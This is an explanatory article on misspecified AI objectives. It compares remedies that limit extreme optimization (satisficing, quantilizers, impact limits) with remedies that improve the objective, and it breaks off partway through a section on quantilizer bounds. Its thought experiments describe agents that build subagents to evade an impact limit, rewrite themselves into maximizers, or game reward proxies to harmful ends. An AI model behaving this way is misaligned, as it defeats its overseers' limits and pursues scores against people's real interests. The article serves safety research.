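# Limiting extreme optimization or improving the objective: two kinds of remedy for misspecified AI goals

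## Two explanations of why strong optimization goes wrong

Many AI systems optimize, meaning that they search through possible actions, or possible settings of their own parameters, for the ones that score highest on a numerical objective. The true objective is what the system's builders want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. The number that the system raises is a proxy for the true objective, and any difference between the two is misspecification. AI safety researchers have long worried that a strong search for high scores on a slightly wrong proxy will settle on an extreme plan that nobody wanted. A plan is more extreme the further it is from what an ordinary or trusted agent would do in the same situation. Researchers have proposed two families of remedy. Extremity-limiting remedies leave the proxy as it is and restrict how far the system may go in pursuing it. Specification-improving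 remedies bring the proxy, or the system's beliefs about the true objective, closer to the true objective.

### The cauldron

The usual illustration comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom keeps pouring until it has flooded the workshop. Soares (2017) recast the scene as a computer program in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. In the transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares then led, the program earns a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. It estimates the expected score of each available action and carries out one that scores about as high as its time and resources allow. Mickey's preferences contain more terms: 1 for a full cauldron, 0 for an empty one, −10 for a flooded workshop, +0.2 if the result is funny,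 −1,000,000 if someone dies, and many others that he never wrote down.

Soares attributes the flood partly to the terms missing from the program's score and partly to how the program uses that score. The program maximizes its *expected* score, and another bucket of water can raise that score even when the cauldron is almost certainly full. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might require water slightly above the brim.

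Suppose that pouring four buckets and stopping fills the cauldron with probability 99.9 per cent, and that continuing to pour raises this to 99.99 per cent. (Both percentages come from Yudkowsky's wiki article *Edge instantiation*, which works through the same story.) Continuing raises the expected proxy score from 0.999 to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009. But the flood subtracts 10 on Mickey's scale, so the true value falls from 0.999 to about −9. The program keeps pouring because that raises its proxy score. The incentive would be stronger if the score rose with every bucket, but putting a ceiling on the score does not by itself remove it.

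The harm therefore requires both an error in the proxy and a search strong enough to find it. If the program's score had included the −10 for a flood, the same search would have stopped at four buckets. The original score would also have been harmless if the program had considered only what a hired hand would do with a bucket and a cauldron.

### Ten thousand plans

A smaller example isolates these two conditions. An agent can choose among 10,000 plans. One plan scores highest on the proxy but has a true value of −1,000, and the other 9,999 are harmless. An agent that maximizes the proxy always picks the bad plan, while one that chooses uniformly at random picks it with a probability of 1 in 10,000, for an average loss of 0.1.

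Most searches fall somewhere between these. The agent might draw *n* different plans at random and carry out the one with the highest proxy score. It then chooses the bad plan whenever the draw includes it, which has probability *n*/10,000. The risk is 0.1 per cent with ten plans, 1 per cent with a hundred and 50 per cent with five thousand. The proxy stays the same as *n* grows, but there is more optimization pressure, which is how strongly a search or training process favours high proxy scores over its starting behaviour.

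The proxy in this example is wrong about a single plan. An auditor who checked 100 random plans against the true objective would find no error 99 times out of 100. The maximizer fails every time because it chooses the top-ranked plan, which is the one the proxy gets wrong. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a proxy will behave under strong search. The error's position in the ranking matters more, because the maximizer would never have chosen the same plan if it had scored in the middle.

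Designers could fix the example by correcting the proxy or by weakening the search, and the two fixes require different knowledge. To correct the proxy, they must know which plan is bad or have a method for finding out. To weaken the search, they do not need to know which plan is bad, but they need good reason to think that an ordinary draw would rarely produce a bad one. If half of the 10,000 plans were disastrous, a random choice would be disastrous half the time. Weakening the search also has a drawback, since some of the harmless plans may be much more useful than others and a random choice will usually miss them.

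The random draw in this example serves as a base policy, the trusted or initial behaviour from which designers measure departures. For a language model, the base policy is usually the model before the training stage that optimizes the proxy. In other settings, it might be a record of how people have done the task.

Developers of language models often use a reward model, a learned function that predicts human preferences, as the proxy in training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that a reward learned from data always has some error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how one such error could arise. Informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Selecting for a high predicted reward then produces longer answers that are no better. For programming and mathematics, developers can instead use a verifier, an automated check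 such as a unit test, which runs code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right ones. A verifier does not need to predict preferences, but code can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers.

### Variables that the objective leaves out

In the 10,000-plan example, the bad plan ranks highest by assumption. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gave a general reason to expect bad plans at the top. If a system can adjust *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

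This happens because the score doesn't penalize changes to a neglected variable. If changing it frees a little time, material or probability for the variables that do count, the search will change it as far as possible. Russell's "often" is a necessary qualification, because a neglected variable with no bearing on the score may stay where it was. But in physical and social settings most things draw on shared resources, so it is hard to count on a variable having no bearing on the score.

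Yudkowsky applies the point to an early proposal by Bill Hibbard, who suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile and training them to recognize smiles from pictures. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system with this goal would fill all the space it could reach with microscopic smiley faces. If a fixed quantity of matter *M* goes into faces that each use an amount *s*, the number of faces is *M*/*s*. Halving *s* doubles the score, so the optimum is the smallest face that still counts as one, even though the objective doesn't include size. The abstract of Jessica Taylor's work on limited optimization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reproduces, gives a more realistic example. An agent that maximizes its stock market winnings may cause a crash if its objective doesn't penalize one.

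Yudkowsky calls this tendency edge instantiation, meaning that the highest-scoring solution tends to be an unnatural extreme case of what people asked for. He distinguishes it from plain ambiguity. "Smile" covers many things besides happy people, and a system that picked one of them at random might well surprise its designers. A system that maximizes its score systematically favors whichever reading permits the highest score. Proponents of either kind of remedy can cite this example, because the objective left out what mattered about smiling and the search selected an extreme case of what the objective allowed.

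### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it. Two of them, the regressional and the extremal, are directly relevant to the choice between limiting the search and improving the proxy.

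Regressional Goodhart happens when people select on a noisy measure. In the simplest model, the proxy *M* equals the goal *G* plus normally distributed noise. An option with a very high *M* probably has a high *G*, but it probably also benefited from the noise, so its true value tends to fall short of its score. If goal and noise are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the expected true value is half the score. An option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 8 is worth 4. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Taller players do tend to be better, but the chosen players will on average be less able than the general trend would lead a recruiter to expect.

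A maximizer in this model overestimates what it will get, yet it still does best by taking the top option. A Bayesian estimate corrects the overestimate by combining the measurement with prior knowledge of what values are typical, which discounts high scores by the right amount. Sometimes it also improves the choice. Demski and Garrabrant consider a quantity with variance 1 that is observed with 10 either added or subtracted, with equal probability. Suppose the typical value is zero and two options read 11.2 and −8.5. The first has the higher reading, but anyone who knows how the error works will infer true values of about 1.2 and 1.5 and choose the second. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that the calculation is often intractable and that the result is only as good as its assumptions.

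Regressional effects are mild only if very large errors are rare enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error, and finds only a very weak effect when the error is normally distributed. The result can be different for heavy-tailed errors, whose very large values are rare but not exponentially rare. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, which then mostly reflect very large errors.

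Extremal Goodhart concerns extreme values of a proxy, at which nobody has compared it with the goal. Worlds with such values may differ from the ordinary ones in which the proxy tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In one, model insufficiency, the designers fit too simple a rule. Suppose the true value of an input *x* is *x* − *x*³/300, and the designers have only seen inputs between 0 and 3. The rule "value equals *x*" fits well in that range, since at *x* = 3 the proxy is 3 and the true value is 2.91. As a search raises *x* further, the true value climbs to about 6.7 at *x* = 10 and then falls, reaching −60 at *x* = 30, where the proxy is 30. Everything past *x* = 10 is overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective falls.

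The other way is a change in regime, where a rule that is correct on one side of a boundary fails on the other. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design tolerance. Measured speed may predict damage well up to that limit and badly beyond it. The 10,000-plan example is an abrupt case of this, with a single plan beyond the boundary. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. They warn that the problems strong optimization will cause may not appear under weak optimization.

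The two mechanisms favour different remedies. If the proxy's only flaw is normally distributed noise, a more accurate measure helps, while a weaker search only loses value, because the option with the second-best score has a lower expected true value than the one with the best. If the proxy breaks down beyond some boundary, a search that stops short of the boundary keeps most of the gains and avoids the collapse. A better proxy also helps in that case, but only if it is accurate in the region the search will reach, where designers have the fewest observations. Much of the disagreement over which kind of remedy to prefer comes from different expectations about which mechanism will dominate and how much anyone can learn about unfamiliar regions in advance.

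Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining categories involve intervention. Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the proxy breaks the link between the proxy and the goal, as when a teacher changes grades and nobody learns more. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with goals of its own manipulates the proxy. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the mechanisms tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization power increases. If they are right, preventing the early ones is little evidence that the later ones will also be prevented.

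### Three routes and the remedies along them

Given Russell's observation, Yudkowsky argues that designers of powerful agents must build at least one of three kinds of agent, unless they find another solution. The first is a full-coverage agent, whose objective includes everything that people care about. The second is a limited optimizer, which produces only solutions that people would regard as non-extreme and whose internal stages do not push towards extremes either. He says ambiguity would still be a severe problem for a limited optimizer, but the agent would have no systematic drive to exploit it. The third is a low-impact agent, which avoids large effects on anything that people see as important, and also on a great many things that nobody particularly values.

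Full coverage aims to improve the objective, while limited optimization aims to restrain how extremely the agent pursues it. Low impact is a hybrid. It changes the objective by adding a penalty for side effects, but the penalty is meant to keep the agent's actions modest, not to describe what anyone wants from the task. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) made a similar distinction in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which named two main obstacles: specifying the right objective, and avoiding harm when the objective does not quite match the designers' intentions.

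The table below sorts the main proposals and marks the hybrids. The KL divergence in its third row measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, in units called nats.

| Remedy | Diagnosis | What it changes | What designers must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | The search goes on after the result is good enough | The agent accepts any option whose score passes a threshold | A threshold that ordinary plans can reach |
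| Quantilizing | The proxy's worst errors collect at the top of the ranking | The agent picks at random from the top fraction *q* of options, weighted by the base policy | A base policy that is safe on average, and a value for *q* |
| KL penalty | Training carries the system too far from its starting behaviour | Training subtracts a charge for KL divergence from the base policy | An acceptable base policy, and the size of the charge |
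| Bounded search | The system compares too many plans | Designers cap computing time, the number of plans or the available actions | How much search the proxy can bear |
| Conservatism: familiar options | Nobody has checked the proxy on unfamiliar plans | The agent prefers plans that resemble known ones | Examples of acceptable plans, and a measure of resemblance |
| Conservatism: every hypothesis (hybrid) | No single proxy is reliable at its extremes | The agent prefers plans that score acceptably under every plausible objective | A set of objectives that includes one close to the true objective |
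| Impact penalty (hybrid) | Neglected variables move too far | The objective gains a charge for side effects | Which effects to count, and from what baseline |
| Human review of unusual cases (hybrid) | The proxy is least reliable on unusual plans | People judge those plans, and their verdict replaces or corrects the score | How to recognize an unusual plan, and reviewers able to judge it |
| Full-coverage objective | The proxy omits things that people care about | Designers add the missing terms | A complete account of what people care about |
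| Value learning | Nobody can write the full objective by hand | The system infers it from demonstrations, comparisons or corrections | How human behaviour reflects what people want |
| Bayesian correction | High scores contain lucky errors | The system discounts each score by its expected error | A realistic model of values and errors |
| Uncertainty over objectives | The system treats its proxy as certain | The system weighs several possible objectives and takes human behaviour as evidence about them | A prior that gives some weight to the true objective |
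| Amplified human judgement | One person cannot evaluate what a capable system does | Many simulated copies of a person split a problem into parts and answer it together | How to divide problems into parts that a person can judge |

Human review combines both kinds of remedy because extreme plans trigger the review, and the reviewers' verdicts provide information about the true objective. Conservatism across hypotheses also combines them. It requires a serious account of what people might want, which is work on the specification, and uses that account to rule out plans that do well under only one interpretation.

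Even remedies that only limit extreme optimization draw on some knowledge of the true objective, because someone has to supply the base policy. If a quantilizer chooses among demonstrations by skilled people, those demonstrations already reflect preferences that the proxy leaves out. For example, a person filling a cauldron avoids flooding the workshop, even though they would not think to state that preference.

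## What thought experiments and conceptual arguments show

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, in 1955. AI safety researchers have described four ways in which a satisficer filling a cauldron might still flood the workshop, even though four buckets of water would meet any reasonable standard.

### How a satisficer could still flood the workshop

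The word "satisficer" covers two designs. One maximizes the expected value of a capped score, where a full cauldron earns 1 and nothing earns more. The other accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold, such as 0.999.

The cauldron program has a capped score, but it keeps pouring to become more certain of success. Yudkowsky imagines such an agent building subagents that fill the cauldron again and again, in case one of them malfunctions or something removes the water. Raising the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent adds 0.0009 to the expected score, and the next step adds only 0.00009, but the score has no penalty for taking either step. Designers could add a penalty for effort. A penalty of 0.0005 per step would allow the first of these steps and stop the second, so it would have to be larger to prevent both. It would also be a new term in the objective, and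 someone would have to set its size correctly.

A threshold on the expected score removes this incentive, because 0.999 is already enough. But flooding the workshop has an expected score of 0.9999, which also passes, and the rule does not determine which passing plan the agent carries out. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 plans in the earlier example pass, including the bad plan at the top. A satisficer that picks among them at random has a 0.5 per cent chance of choosing the bad plan. If only ten plans pass, the chance is 10 per cent. This is much safer than maximizing, but the risk grows as the designers raise the threshold.

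Real planners rarely pick plans at random. Some process proposes them in order, and that process may itself optimize for something. Yudkowsky's example is a planning routine that minimizes its own use of disk space. Suppose that "keep pouring" takes less space to store than "pour four buckets, check the level, stop and shut down". The routine then proposes "keep pouring" first, and the threshold check accepts it even though it causes a flood. To prevent this, designers would have to find every ranking of plans inside the agent, including those unrelated to water.

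The remaining failure is that a satisficer may create a maximizer. Stuart Armstrong made the case in a short essay, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. If *U* is the score, then in general

E[*U*, given that an agent maximizing *U* exists] ≥ E[*U*, given that an agent satisficing *U* exists],

because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes does not. (Armstrong makes an exception for worlds in which others punish maximizers.) So if some complicated strategy would meet the threshold, the satisficer could also meet it by rewriting itself as a maximizer and leaving the strategy to its new self. For an agent that can modify its own code, this may be the easier course. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about subagents: a satisficer has no need to build other satisficers if a maximizer would also be good enough.

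A reader of Armstrong's essay supplied a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet its goal. Sally, a satisficer, needs an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too few. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Another reader objected that Sally could choose her whole strategy before the toss and resolve to refuse the nine. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that plans this way already behaves like a maximizer.

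Sally must choose the highest-scoring strategy when it is the only one that passes the threshold. When several strategies pass, she can choose among them by whatever rule she used before, and the threshold gives her no reason to favor the highest score. Armstrong's argument therefore shows that becoming a maximizer is often acceptable to a satisficer, which is a weaker claim than his title's, that satisficers want to become maximizers. This is still a serious problem for anyone relying on satisficing for safety, because the threshold does nothing to discourage the change.

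### Aiming at a target instead of a minimum

In the same discussion, a critic of Armstrong's definition proposed instead a score of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this score would avoid becoming a paperclip maximizer, since a maximizer would overshoot that range. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) describes SatisfIA, a research programme that also replaces maximization, using goals it calls aspirations. The programme is based on the view that maximizing is unsafe unless the objective perfectly matches the desired outcomes.

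In the simplest design, the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity *equal* a target. An agent told to give the cauldron a 99.9 per cent chance of being full would miss its target if it raised the chance to 99.99 per cent.

The agent calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could reach from each situation. It then picks one action it expects to fall short of the target and one it expects to exceed it, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. If an action already matches the target, the agent can take that one. Once it sees the result, it sets a new target within the range it can still reach and repeats the procedure.

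Suppose the agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days, and its target is one apple in total. It could end up with zero to two apples, so the target is in the middle of the range. Buying none on the first day leaves a range of zero to one, with a middle of 0.5. Buying one leaves a range of one to two, with a middle of 1.5. Choosing between these options with a fair coin makes the average one. The agent tosses a coin again on the second day, so it ends with zero, one or two apples with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Heitzig's team proved that the average always equals the target if the target is attainable and the agent's model of the world predicts correctly.

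However, an agent can meet a target on average while producing extreme outcomes. An agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial global temperature could do so by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. To avoid this, the designers look for intermediate actions. Many policies usually meet a moderate target, whereas only one or very few maximize a score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the guarantee of meeting a target on average to goals with several criteria, and suggests using the remaining freedom to choose actions by safety criteria.

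Good safety criteria have been hard to find. In one of the team's examples, an agent must finish the week with fourteen apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. One rule against extreme actions made it harvest six on each of the first two days. A similar rule made it do nothing for four days and then harvest at the limit at the end of the week. The team attributes both results to the rules evaluating only one step at a time. It also advises against strictly minimizing any such criterion, because a safety criterion that omits something is itself a misspecified objective.

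A target removes the drive for ever greater certainty. Heitzig argues that it also helps with side effects that designers did not anticipate, because an agent with a modest target will exploit them less than a maximizer would. That is plausible if large side effects mostly come from pursuing large scores, but the safety criteria still have to rule out any extreme plan that happens to hit a modest target. The team also leaves aside, for now, the possibility that its agent might cause *other* agents to maximize, so Armstrong's worry remains open.

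### Limits on impact

Designers might instead forbid large effects. Yudkowsky imagines an instruction to move no more than 50 kilograms of material in total. This leaves room for the job, since four ten-litre buckets of water weigh 40 kilograms. But the agent moves less than 50 kilograms to build a small subagent, which builds others, and together they flood the workshop. The agent has not broken the rule, because the rule covers only what the agent moves itself.

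The obvious fix is to count what the subagents move as well, but the rule would then have to specify which consequences to attribute to the agent. Almost any action has a long chain of consequences, some of which would have happened anyway. If the agent tells a neighbour that the well is full and the neighbour waters a field, it is unclear whether the agent has moved several tonnes of water. When Yudkowsky last edited his article in 2016, he knew of no formal measure of impact that plausibly had the right intuitive meaning.

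Even a perfect measure of a system's effect on the world would let some unwanted solutions through, because a solution can meet the wording of a request, miss its purpose, and still change very little. A system that has to produce one smiling face could make a face a few molecules across. This is less worrying than a solution that does widespread damage, since the designers have lost little and can try again. It is more serious when people rely on the result. If an inspection system writes "safe" in a report without examining the bridge, it changes only a few characters in a file, so a limit on physical effects would do little to prevent it.

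### Patching the objective

The 50-kilogram rule is also an example of patching, in which designers notice a bad optimum and forbid it. Yudkowsky argues that the best remaining plan will probably be another extreme one. The features that made the forbidden plan score well still add as much to the score, and some other plan is likely to have most of them.

How much a patch achieves depends on how many bad plans outrank the best good one. In the 10,000-plan example there is only one, so a single patch solves the problem. If the top fifty plans were all bad, designers could forbid forty-nine of them and a maximizer would still choose the remaining bad one. Yudkowsky expects powerful agents to be in something like the second situation, but he presents this as a hypothesis. He claims that most simple attempts to solve the problem will fail, but not that it is unsolvable.

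Designers could not find all fifty in advance by checking every plan. With ten steps and twenty options at each step, there are about 10 trillion possible plans, and checking one per second would take more than 300,000 years. People can instead rule out whole classes of plans, such as any that harm a bystander. But they can only rule out classes they have thought of, and Yudkowsky is concerned with agents that search a larger space than people do. He adds that an agent's options can grow. A system that learned to value smiles might at first be able to produce them only by making people happy. It would then behave well in every test until it acquired another way to produce them.

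The argument assumes that human values are complex. If they were simple, designers could write them down in full, and the highest-scoring plan would be what people wanted, however extreme it was. The argument also relies on the orthogonality thesis, which here means that a capable search does not automatically select what its designers intended.

The complexity of human values is a stronger argument against fixing an objective with a short list of patches than against having a system learn the objective. A person's face is too complex to describe fully in words, yet a system can learn to recognize it from photographs. Someone who favors improving the objective can therefore accept that values are complex but deny that anyone needs to write them down. The remaining difficulty is the errors in what the system has learned, and where they fall in its ranking of plans.

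### Whether extremity is itself the hazard

Remedies that limit extreme optimization treat distance from ordinary behaviour as a danger sign, but people want some extreme outcomes. Nobody had eradicated a human disease before smallpox, so a rule favouring familiar results would have counted against the attempt. Ordinary behaviour can also be terrible. In a slaveholding society, a base policy that imitates what people usually do would include keeping slaves.

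A single action can look ordinary and still do great harm. A nurse who gives ten times the correct dose makes much the same movements as one who gives the right dose. A penalty for unusual doses would catch this error but a penalty for unusual movements would not, so the designers must already know that the dose matters.

Whether an extreme outcome is harmful depends partly on which variable is extreme. The smallpox campaign made an extreme change in the number of cases, which people cared about, mainly through vaccination, which doctors had used for generations. In the cauldron story, the extreme variable is the depth of water on the floor, which the score leaves out. The two examples differ in whether anyone has checked that a large change in the variable is good. Extremity is a useful warning sign because people have usually checked only the ordinary range, and because they depend on many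 conditions, such as a dry floor, that large changes tend to disrupt. However, a system that avoids extreme outcomes will sometimes reject beneficial ones, such as eradicating a disease.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI systems modelled on the human brain, considers that loss too great. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have to find and carry out unconventional strategies, because otherwise it could not compete with or stop rogue systems that accept no such limits. He therefore rejects schemes that keep an AGI's behaviour close to past examples. His argument depends on this forecast. If society can contain rogue systems by other means, or if most valuable work consists of familiar tasks, a system restricted to ordinary methods loses much less.

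### Agents that do not search for high evaluations

Both kinds of remedy usually assume an agent that generates plans, grades them and carries out the one with the highest grade. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks this assumption creates much of the difficulty. He argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that robust grading, meaning grading that stays accurate under a determined search for its errors, is unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural.

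Turner illustrates the argument with a mother whose child has been misbehaving at school. She could make the child care about what she would *evaluate* as hard work and good behaviour, or about working hard and behaving well. At first the two versions of the child act alike. But suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans involving the teacher slightly too highly. The child who cares about her evaluations starts spending time near the gym. As he becomes more intelligent, he looks for larger errors in her evaluations, and he might eventually find a strange scribble that she would rate at 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The child who cares about working hard has no reason to draw the scribble, because drawing it isn't hard work.

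Turner objects to agents whose only aim is a high evaluation, not to evaluation itself. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not searching for plans that fool his own sense of fun. Turner also accepts grading an agent's behaviour during training, which he sees as a way of shaping what it values. He argues that an agent that values diamonds would avoid lines of thought likely to corrupt its judgement about them, because corrupted judgement leads to fewer diamonds. In his view, the agent's values could also be imperfect without disaster, since a person who loves pink diamonds and one who loves white diamonds would both produce diamonds if given great power.

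This is an important correction to the patching argument, which assumes that something inside the agent always looks for the highest-scoring plan. But training still has to instil the value, and it can instil the wrong one. Critics in the discussion of Turner's essays imagined a trainer who accidentally rewards a system for producing *pictures* of diamonds. The system would then pursue pictures with all its ability, without any wish to deceive itself. They also imagined a child whose mother has instilled in him a love of difficult work for its own sake, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. His mother would see him as exploiting a gap between what she wanted and what she instilled, though he would see no error.

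Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, also questions whether loosely organized values would last. A person who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays, and so ignores free money that day, will regret it on Wednesday and try to change. Gillen infers that long-term goals give an agent an incentive to merge or remove values that apply only in some contexts, but he is unsure how strong this incentive is. If it is strong, an agent that starts out as Turner describes may become more like a maximizer as it reorganizes its values.

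Turner's argument weakens the inference from "the values are imperfect" to "the outcome will be terrible". It is unclear how imperfect the values can be before the outcome becomes terrible, and the answer depends on the kind of imperfection. For someone who wants diamonds, an AI that prefers white diamonds to pink ones is harmless, but an AI that prefers pictures of diamonds is not.

### When to stop changing an agent's desires

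Byrnes describes a related problem in training a system with two learning processes, one that improves its picture of the world and one that adjusts its desires to fit a reward function. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires match the reward, including its errors. If the reward depends on human feedback, the system may come to want good feedback by any means, even kidnapping people's families, in Byrnes's example. He calls this over-sculpting. The natural remedy is to stop adjusting the desires before they fit too well, while letting the system keep learning about the world.

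Byrnes argues that stopping training after a fixed time is too crude. Early stopping works in ordinary machine learning because a model tends to learn the simple, real pattern before the noise. He doubts that a system would likewise learn good intentions first. It might learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because getting caught immediately annoys someone. Its desires would then be wrong from the first update, and stopping early would preserve them.

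Byrnes finds a more selective approach in human compassion. In his account, which he says is simplified, people learn how to feel about others mainly when those others are physically present, and the learning pauses when they are not. Most people therefore don't gradually learn to exploit absent friends, even though they might benefit from it.

Stopping too soon, or under-sculpting, is also dangerous, partly because the result depends on accidents, such as which desires the system acquired first. Byrnes worries more about what he calls concept extrapolation. Suppose that designers find the concept of "human flourishing" inside a system, make it the system's strongest desire and then stop all further changes. New technology will eventually create situations in which the things people associate with flourishing conflict. A person would consult their own reactions to work out what seems good.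 The system has the concept but not those reactions, so it may extend the concept in a way that people would find appalling. Byrnes expects the mistakes to be blatant, though he admits that this is "a vibe" without much of a crisp argument to support it.

One reader replied that language models already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions absorbed from human writing and from training on written principles. The reader also argued that much of human morality comes from culture rather than innate instincts, so a system without those instincts could still learn it. Byrnes accepts that current language models are basically fine, which he attributes mainly to their imitation of human text. He expects later systems to rely much more on reinforcement learning, or to abandon imitation entirely. The two therefore disagree largely about how future systems will be trained.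 If imitation stays dominant, a system may share enough human reactions to extend concepts sensibly, which would make it more attractive to stop adjusting its desires early.

As another reader pointed out, a system can be under-sculpted and over-sculpted at once, so the two are not opposite ends of a scale with a safe setting in between. The system might have learned to exploit one error in the reward and still have captured only roughly what its designers meant by flourishing.

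### How often these failures would happen

A single thought experiment can refute the claim that a remedy always works. The subagents in the workshop show that limiting an agent's own movements does not guarantee a small effect. How often an agent would evade the limit depends on how hard it is to build subagents compared with carrying four buckets, which plans the agent considers first, and how many of the acceptable plans do harm. These are all set by assumption in the story. Armstrong likewise assumes that a self-improving agent can easily turn itself into a maximizer, and Turner assumes that the mother succeeds in giving her child the value she intended.

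Experience with weak systems may not settle the matter either. Like Demski and Garrabrant, Yudkowsky expects the problem to be mild or invisible in them. He and someone who thinks the problem is imaginary would therefore both predict years of harmless behaviour from such systems. Their predictions differ on what happens as agents improve, so a more useful test would keep the proxy fixed, increase the optimization pressure and measure whether the true value begins to fall.

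## Theorems about limiting the search

A theorem can bound the harm a limited search does even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. To apply it, designers have to know something else, usually about the base policy or about how wrong the proxy can be.

### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a paper that MIRI announced in November 2015 as an "error-tolerant framework for software agents". A quantilizer ranks its options by proxy score and keeps the top-scoring ones that together account for a fraction *q* of the base policy's choices. It then picks one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as the base policy. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base policy. As *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to options the base policy might take.

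Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the base policy chooses option *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer does. Options below the cutoff have *Q*(*a*) = 0. Those above it have a combined probability of *q* under the base policy and 1 under the quantilizer, so each becomes 1/*q* times as likely. (An option that straddles the cutoff gains less.) Therefore *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every option. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that the proxy leaves out, which is zero or positive. Then

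E_Q[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*) = E_D[*c*]/*q*.

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the base policy's, whatever *c* is.

In the 10,000-plan example, a random choice has an expected harm of 0.1. A quantilizer with *q* = 1 per cent draws from the top hundred plans, so it picks the bad one 1 per cent of the time. Its expected harm is therefore 10, which is exactly the ceiling. A maximizer would cause a harm of 1,000.

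Under these assumptions, no other strategy offers a better guarantee for the same proxy score. An opponent who sees the strategy and then decides which options are harmful, keeping the base policy's average harm at 0.1, would put all the harm on the option whose probability the strategy had raised by the largest factor. The guarantee therefore depends only on that factor. Among strategies that never raise a probability by more than a factor of 1/*q*, the quantilizer earns the highest proxy score, because it raises the probabilities of the top-ranked options by the full factor and never picks the rest.

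*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers agents that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to demonstrations. If the options form a continuum, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the possible harm from such an agent has no limit. This is because the base policy gives any exact angle a probability of zero, so an agent that always picks one angle raises that angle's probability by an infinite factor.

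### What the guarantee costs

The ceiling applies to good options as well as bad ones. If the base policy would produce a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 1 per cent would produce it at most once in 10,000. A quantilizer is therefore little help to designers who want results far beyond the base policy's reach.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the base policy is. If trusted people cause a disaster once in a thousand attempts, the same quantilizer could cause one in as many as a tenth of its attempts. If their rate is one in a million, the quantilizer's limit is one in 10,000. A rate of one in a million is hard to confirm, because 95 per cent confidence would require observing about three million attempts without a disaster.

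The factor compounds over repeated choices. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and the base policy takes each step once in a thousand opportunities, so it causes the disaster once in a billion. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 1 per cent may take each step one time in ten and cause the disaster one time in a thousand. Ranking whole three-step plans and quantilizing once keeps the rate to at most one in ten million. But the factor of 100 must then cover all three steps, which leaves an average factor of about 4.6 per step.

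Even with a good base policy, *q* can be too large or too small. Suppose that the top 0.1 per cent of plans are harmful, the next 4.9 per cent are excellent and the remaining 95 per cent are mediocre. With *q* = 50 per cent, the agent picks a mediocre plan 90 per cent of the time. With *q* = 0.1 per cent, it always picks a harmful one. With *q* = 5 per cent, it picks an excellent plan 98 per cent of the time and a harmful one 2 per cent of the time. Designers who don't know where the harmful plans begin can't tell which of these cases they are in. At worst, every plan with a high proxy score is harmful and no value of *q* helps, so the designers need a different proxy.

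Designers can make the favourable arrangement more likely by capping the score and making the task easy. If four full buckets are already beside the cauldron, many ordinary plans score close to the maximum. A quantilizer will then probably choose one of these plans, if the designers are right about what is easy.

### When imitating or maximizing does better

The bound assumes that the proxy can only overrate a plan. That is plausible for a program graded by unit tests, which can be much worse than its grade but is rarely much better. Carey asks what happens when the proxy can also underrate a plan.

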